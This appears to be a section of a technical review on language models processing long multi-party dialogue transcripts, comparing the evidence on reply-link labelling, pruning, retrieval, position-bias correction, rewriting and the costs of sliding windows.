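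Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell which remark answers which. In one scene, Rachel is talking about her feelings on the phone while Ross plays a game with friends nearby. Ross's mention of the colour green makes no sense as a reply to her, but only the sound and picture show that two conversations are going on. In scenes with seven or more speakers, a trained model with access to the audio scored 87.5, compared with 79.9 for the text-only one. The two were built on different versions of Qwen, so the audio may not account for the whole difference. Even so, some links will remain uncertain in a text transcript, whatever the length of the prompt.

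Naming the relation between two utterances was even harder. GPT-4o's score fell to 35.9 when it had to get both the link and the relation right, and the best of the trained models reached 55.1. A Llama model trained on another dataset often confused a contrast with a correction, or a request for clarification with a follow-up to an earlier question. People also had trouble agreeing on the relations, with a kappa of 0.60, so some of these errors reflect unclear categories.

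The general-purpose models seem to have had to give all of a scene's links in one reply. If so, this was whole-transcript prompting on a small scale, with about 13 labels per call instead of 197. GPT-4o's score of 78.1 is well below what a careful reader would achieve, but far above its kappa of 0.10 on whole student transcripts. The two corpora are too different to compare closely, but asking for every link at once doesn't by itself make performance collapse when the list is short.

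Feeding a model its earlier mistakes also did little harm at this length. One of the trained models normally receives the links and relations it has already predicted. Without them, its score for links rose from 84.7 to 85.0, and its score for links and relations together rose from 53.4 to 54.6.

### Missing context and mistaken addressees

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?*, tested whether a model uses the earlier part of a short conversation at all. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, write the next speaker's turn in podcast excerpts averaging 8.5 turns and 3.6 speakers. They then removed a random 30% of the conversation but always kept the last two turns.

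The model's score, based on the words its reply shared with the real one, barely changed, falling from 19.9 to 19.4 in English and rising from 18.4 to 18.5 in Chinese. Hu, Cui and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the most recent turns and makes little use of the rest.

That is plausible, but the measure would miss many differences in understanding. A conversation can continue in many sensible ways, so even someone who understood it perfectly would rarely predict the actual words. In one published example, the presenter introduces a discussion of Kamala Harris's media strategy, while the model's version introduces one about migration. The printed context includes Harris but doesn't mention her media strategy. A model nearly nine times as large scored only about one point higher in English, which also suggests the measure leaves little room for improvement. Removing 30% of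 such a short excerpt deletes only about two turns, which may not have mattered to the reply.

Choosing an addressee is a clearer test because it has a right answer. *Do LLMs suffer from Multi-Party Hangover?* (2024) describes experiments with Llama-2-13B-chat on technical-support chats among three to six people. The model was given a conversation and the name of the next speaker, and had to choose whom that person would address. The options were everyone who had spoken, plus an invented user whom the model would pick only if it were guessing at random.

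The model did best when the prompt listed who had addressed whom. Adding the messages helped little, and giving the model only the messages sometimes led to very poor results. When the model instead had to choose which of two messages came next, the list of addressees was no use without the text of the conversation. So even in a short chat, the model had trouble working out from the messages who was talking to whom, although it could use that information when the prompt supplied it.

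Accuracy was high for speakers who had dealt with only one or two others, and dropped sharply for those who had dealt with three or more. Some of that drop would occur even if the model understood both groups equally well, because naming the person a speaker addressed before is a good guess when there has been only one, but not when the speaker is helping four people at once. An average over all speakers therefore hides how well the model does when it has to follow the conversation. Llama-2-13B is an old model, and newer ones may do better with speakers who address several people. But these errors occurred in short chats, so a sliding window wouldn't remove them.

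## Trials of remedies: segments, retrieval and reordering

If a remedy acts on only one of the four candidate causes and accuracy recovers, that cause was probably lowering accuracy. Most remedies that researchers have tried act on more than one.

| Remedy | Position of the evidence | Length of the prompt | Answers per call | Tangled talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into segments | changes | shorter | usually fewer | mostly unchanged |
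| Retrieving or pruning | changes | shorter | unchanged | less competing talk |
| Recalibrating attention | unchanged, but matters less | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Reordering | changes | unchanged | unchanged | may get worse |
| Rewriting | nearly unchanged | usually longer | unchanged | clearer |

### Splitting a meeting into segments

In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2026) tested summarizing transcripts in segments. They used QMSum, a collection of meeting and parliamentary transcripts that average 10,400 words. Their method cuts each transcript into overlapping segments of 2,048 tokens, and a model writes five candidate summaries of each segment. A search program then tries combinations of one summary per segment, and the same model rates them for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Finally, the model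 edits the best combination to remove repetition.

A simpler version summarizes each segment separately, then edits the joined summaries. Because it uses no search, it is the better test of whether segmenting alone helps. A judge model scored all the summaries from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities.

| Model | Whole transcript | Segments | Segments and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.37 | 4.47 | 4.56 |
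| Gemma-3-12B | 4.43 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.54 | – | – |

Segments helped both smaller models. The search added less for Gemma, and some of the search's benefit may come from selecting summaries on the judge's criteria.

The summaries also differ greatly in length. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 163 words on average from the whole transcript and 487 with segments and search. A longer summary can cover more of a meeting even if the model understood it no better. The judge may also give detailed summaries higher scores, since it gave the human-written reference summaries, which average 65 words, a score of only 3.13. A fairer baseline would be to prompt the model for about 490 words from the whole transcript.

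Word overlap with the references fell from 0.287 to 0.148, but this doesn't show that segments made the summaries worse. Even if a 487-word summary contained every word of a 65-word reference, its precision would be 13% and its F1 only 0.24.

When the 7B model summarized transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens in one call, its summaries were less than 1% of the transcript's length. The model clearly wrote too little, much as the small model in the nursing study left out most of the codes in large batches. Splitting the transcript into segments may help mainly by making the model write something about every part of the meeting.

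In *Beyond Factual QA*, Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from splitting. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 20 questions and answers offering mentor-like guidance for each of 120 podcasts and panel discussions, which averaged over an hour and a half. In one design, the model read the full transcript and wrote all 20 in one reply. In another, a first call divided the transcript by topic and later calls wrote a fixed number of questions per topic. Both designs averaged 4.22 out of 5. Human raters seem to have liked the second design's questions less. The paper's odds ratios imply that splitting more than halved the odds of a better rating for a question's value.

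Splitting shortened the prompts and reduced the number of answers per call, so this result suggests that neither long prompts nor asking for many answers at once did much harm. But a model that ignored the middle of a podcast could still find 20 good questions elsewhere, and the ratings didn't measure coverage.

Two designs that were more elaborate did better. Answering each question from retrieved passages raised the average to 4.33. Writing more questions than needed for each topic and keeping the best raised it to 4.40, but took 316 seconds per recording instead of 78. That design also gave longer, more structured answers, which the human raters may have preferred for their form.

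### Pruning a dialogue to fit the question

Choi, Zhang and Choi (2026), in *DYCP*, shorten the prompt differently for each question. Their method, dynamic context pruning, has five steps:

1. A small model turns each earlier turn of the dialogue into a vector, and does the same for the new question.
2. A program scores each turn by its similarity to the question, then standardises the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
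3. It subtracts 0.6 from every score, so that only turns well above average have a positive score.
4. It finds the run of consecutive turns with the highest total, sets it aside and looks for the next, stopping when the totals fall below 1.0.
5. It puts the selected runs back in their original order and gives them to the language model with the question.

Selecting runs of consecutive turns keeps some turns that would score badly alone. If three turns in a row score 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, they total 1.8, more than any shorter run among them, so the middle turn stays. It might be a "Yeah" or a clarification that connects the other two.

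The longest dialogues in their tests come from LoCoMo, a benchmark of machine-generated conversations between two people over many sessions. Pruning cut the average prompt from 25,750 tokens to 4,982. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 100 by comparing them with the correct ones.

| Model | Full dialogue | Pruned dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2 | 83.1 |
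| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Claude 4.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

Pruning clearly helped the three older models and made almost no difference to the two newer ones. With the full dialogue, GPT-4o did worst when the evidence was in the first 100 turns and better the closer the evidence was to the end. This position bias differs from the U-shaped pattern of the lost-in-the-middle effect. GPT-4.1 showed almost no position bias.

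GPT-4.1 got only 11% of reply links right on whole student transcripts. On LoCoMo, it read a dialogue about seven times as long and answered as well as it did when given a fifth of the text. Length and position therefore did little measurable harm when it had one question to answer. The difference fits the explanation that accuracy drops on the student transcripts because the model must produce roughly 197 labels at once, although LoCoMo's two-person dialogues are also less tangled than group talk.

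Pruning can remove evidence. GPT-4o did worse with the pruned dialogue on 23% of questions, and Choi and colleagues attribute two-thirds of those losses to imperfect retrieval. Removing the least relevant turns from the selected runs also lowered scores slightly.

Keeping only the two ends of a dialogue is much riskier. *TPBench* (2026) tests whether a shortened dialogue preserves both the user's original goal and a late change to it. On one dataset, keeping the first user turn and the most recent turns scored 0.247, compared with 0.645 for the full dialogue. The middle of a prompt can therefore matter even if models use the two ends best.

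### Original wording and extracted notes

Many memory systems store a model's notes on a conversation instead of the conversation itself. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, compared the two approaches by changing only what the system stored, with GPT-4o answering the questions in both cases. One version kept chunks of the original text, up to 512 characters long, while the other kept facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted. The original chunks scored higher, with 43.9% against 28.0% on LoCoMo's harder questions and 67.4% against 45.4% on LongMemEval-S, whose chat histories run to about 115,000 tokens.

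In one set of runs, chunk size accounted for 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap, and most of the rest came from lost wording. Deleting a random fifth of the tokens in each chunk lowered the LoCoMo score from 43.9% to 35.5%. Storing notes alongside the chunks did no detectable harm, so notes can supplement a transcript but are a poor replacement for it. Notes did better on LoCoMo questions with no answer in the dialogue, where the system with notes correctly declined to answer 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the system with chunks.

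The benefit of retrieval depends on the question. These are GPT-4o's scores on LoCoMo, where the first figure is worked out from An's averages.

| Question | Full dialogue, % | Original chunks, % | Extracted notes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | about 86 | 82.6 | 49.3 |
| Several facts | 57.4 | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Times and dates | 62.3 | 50.2 | 31.2 |

Models given only the retrieved chunks answered single-fact questions nearly as well as with the full dialogue, using about a twelfth of the text. They did 22 points worse on questions that need several facts, because the search has to find every one.

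Choi and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4o, on the same benchmark and found the opposite, that pruning improved its answers. Their method kept more than twice as much text, in longer continuous passages, and they sampled questions from the whole benchmark, which has many single-fact questions. On LongMemEval-S, answers based on An's chunks also scored 67.4%, above the published 60.6% for GPT-4o with the full history, although a different judge graded the published answers. Retrieval seems more worthwhile at 115,000 tokens than at 26,000.

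Perfect retrieval would help with the harder questions too. In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the sessions that annotators had marked as containing the evidence. On questions about several facts or about time, accuracy was 4.6 to 17.4 points higher than with the full history. A program searching a real transcript would not have these annotations. Huang and colleagues also found that searching for pairs of neighbouring turns located more of the evidence than searching for single turns, even when the model received the same total number of turns. Larger groups of turns brought no consistent further gain.

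### Subtracting the position bias

Recalibration is the most direct test of the lost-in-the-middle effect because it changes neither the text nor the task. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) treat the attention a document receives as its relevance plus a bias that depends on its position in the prompt, much like the sum that Ma and colleagues use. To measure the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and record how much attention it gets. Because the dummy's relevance is constant, any variation comes from position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document at the same position removes the bias and leaves the real document's relevance minus the dummy's.

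Suppose, as an invented example, that position bias adds 5 units of attention in first place and 1 in tenth. An irrelevant document in first place, with a relevance of 1, gets 6 units, while the right document in tenth place, with a relevance of 3, gets 4. A dummy document with a relevance of 0.5 would get 5.5 in first place and 1.5 in tenth. Subtracting the dummy's attention at each place leaves 0.5 for the irrelevant document and 2.5 for the right one, which reverses their order. The method then shifts the model's attention towards the documents with the highest corrected scores.

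When the right document was in the middle of 20, ranking the documents by raw attention put it in the top three 21% of the time. Correcting the attention for position bias raised that to 68%. The correction also raised answer accuracy for middle documents by 6 to 15 points in two 7-billion-parameter models. This is good evidence that position bias caused some of those models' errors. But recent models lose only a few points in the middle, so the correction has much less room to improve them.

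The method would also be awkward to use on a transcript. It needs the model's attention weights, which commercial services generally don't provide, and an extra pass through the model for each position. Calibrating 197 utterances would take 197 passes over the whole transcript, which is more processing than a sliding window requires.

### Sorting by attention

Another remedy is to move the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, measure attention again and repeat. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting for position bias would make one round of sorting as good as five. They used prompts of about 28,000 tokens and estimated the bias from the documents in the prompt that received little attention, rather than from a dummy document.

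| Model | No sorting, % | One round, % | One corrected round, % | Five rounds, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference to the first model, because one ordinary round had already moved the right document almost to the end. For the second model, which is strongly biased towards the end of the prompt, it closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings on the same questions they used for scoring, so even these results probably overstate its benefit.

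The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. A different estimate of the bias might work better, and the test doesn't rule out position as a cause of the remaining errors. Each new round of sorting measures attention with the relevant document in a better place, so repeated sorting may simply correct position bias more thoroughly than one subtraction can.

Sorting by relevance suits independent documents but is risky for utterances. If someone says the coach leaves at half past eight and later changes it to nine, sorting could put the old time last, where it looks like the final decision. Choi and colleagues avoid this by restoring the original order after selection. Copying the relevant lines to the end of the prompt, with the transcript intact above them, would also be safer than sorting. Like having the model recite the evidence, this places the evidence closer to the answer.

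### Rewriting utterances to make the links explicit

Rewriting is meant to make the conversation clearer, and it leaves the prompt about as long as before or longer. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*, trained a model to fill in missing words and replace vague references in group chats. In one technical-support chat, a user asks about "that", meaning an earlier suggestion. In the rewritten version, the user asks how to create an image of the Windows partition and back up the boot record.

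During training, the rewriter generates several versions of a conversation, and a program discards lines whose meaning differs too much from the original. The program then scores each version on how confidently a separate classifier can tell whom each utterance addresses and how closely a model's next reply matches the real one. The rewriter learns to prefer versions with high scores.

In tests on two sets of support chats, rewriting raised the classifier's accuracy at identifying addressees from 75.3% to 84.2% on one set and from 84.2% to 91.4% on the other. Human raters gave the full system's replies 3.41 out of 4, compared with 3.19 for those of the same base model with ordinary training.

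These gains suggest that vague, incomplete talk causes errors even in short conversations. But the test favours the rewriter, which learned to make this same classifier more confident. As the paper defines it, the rewriter's input also includes the addressee of each utterance, so the rewriter could add that information to the text. Ordinary meeting transcripts don't label addressees. The replies improved partly because the replying model was also trained.

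A fluent rewrite may also drop wording that matters, a risk An found with extracted notes. Putting the clarified line beside the original would avoid this but make the prompt longer.

### The cost of windows

With a sliding window, the model must process more text because each utterance appears in up to 20 prompts. Utterances in the corpus that Ravi and colleagues used average about 18 tokens, so labelling 197 of that length means processing about 70,000 tokens of transcript instead of 3,500.

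The instructions can cost even more. *Tokalator* (2026), a toolkit for estimating prompt costs, gives the input for each call as the fixed instructions plus the text in the window. For a whole transcript, this becomes

total input = N × (S + W × u)

where N is the number of calls, S the length of the instructions, W the number of utterances in the window and u the tokens per utterance. If the instructions for reply links take 1,500 tokens, repeating them 197 times adds about 295,000.

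The table uses the prices that Choi and colleagues list for GPT-4.1 ($2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens) and assumes ten output tokens per label.

| Design | Calls | Transcript tokens read | Instruction tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, all labels | 1 | 3,500 | 1,500 | $0.03 |
| Window of 20, last utterance labelled | 197 | 70,000 | 295,500 | $0.75 |
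| Window of 30, last ten labelled | 20 | 10,700 | 30,000 | $0.10 |
| Whole transcript, one label per call | 197 | 689,500 | 295,500 | $1.99 |

As a compromise, the third design shows the model at least 20 earlier utterances for each one it labels, except near the start of the transcript. That is enough when links never span more than 13 turns. It would cost about an eighth as much as the sliding window. The nursing study suggests that ten labels per call is safe for simple codes, though reply links may be harder.

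Caching can narrow these differences. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if it exactly matches the opening of a recent prompt. With a sliding window, only the instructions match, because the first utterance changes every time. If cached tokens cost a quarter of the normal price, the sliding window would cost about $0.30 and the last design about $0.50. To get this saving, the last design must put the transcript before the utterance to be labelled. McCammon makes a similar point about searches for quotations, where putting the query first prevents most of the caching.

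Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judge models grading one criterion per request with the same models grading a whole list at once. Separate requests roughly tripled the number of prompt tokens, but for one model, the output, including its reasoning, still made up 79% of the cost. A reasoning model that reasons separately about each of 197 utterances could therefore cost far more than the table suggests.

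### Local links, single facts and totals

Windows are the best choice for reply links and other local labels, since nearly all the evidence is a few lines away. The lines should be numbered and stay in order. Thread labels can help with later coding, but another method has to produce them first.

A recent model can usually find a single fact in a whole transcript if the prompt asks one question at a time. Retrieval is worthwhile when the model is older or the history has 100,000 tokens or more. The retrieved text should keep the original wording and include a few neighbouring lines.

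Retrieval works badly for totals and other aggregation tasks, as GPT-5's keyword searches of the game transcripts showed. If the model instead labels the relevant events in each segment of the transcript and an ordinary program adds them up, the model doesn't have to search or do arithmetic. Segments can overlap for a summary, where editing can remove repetition, but in a total the overlap would cause some events to be counted twice. For a total, each utterance should belong to only one segment, with the preceding lines shown only as context.
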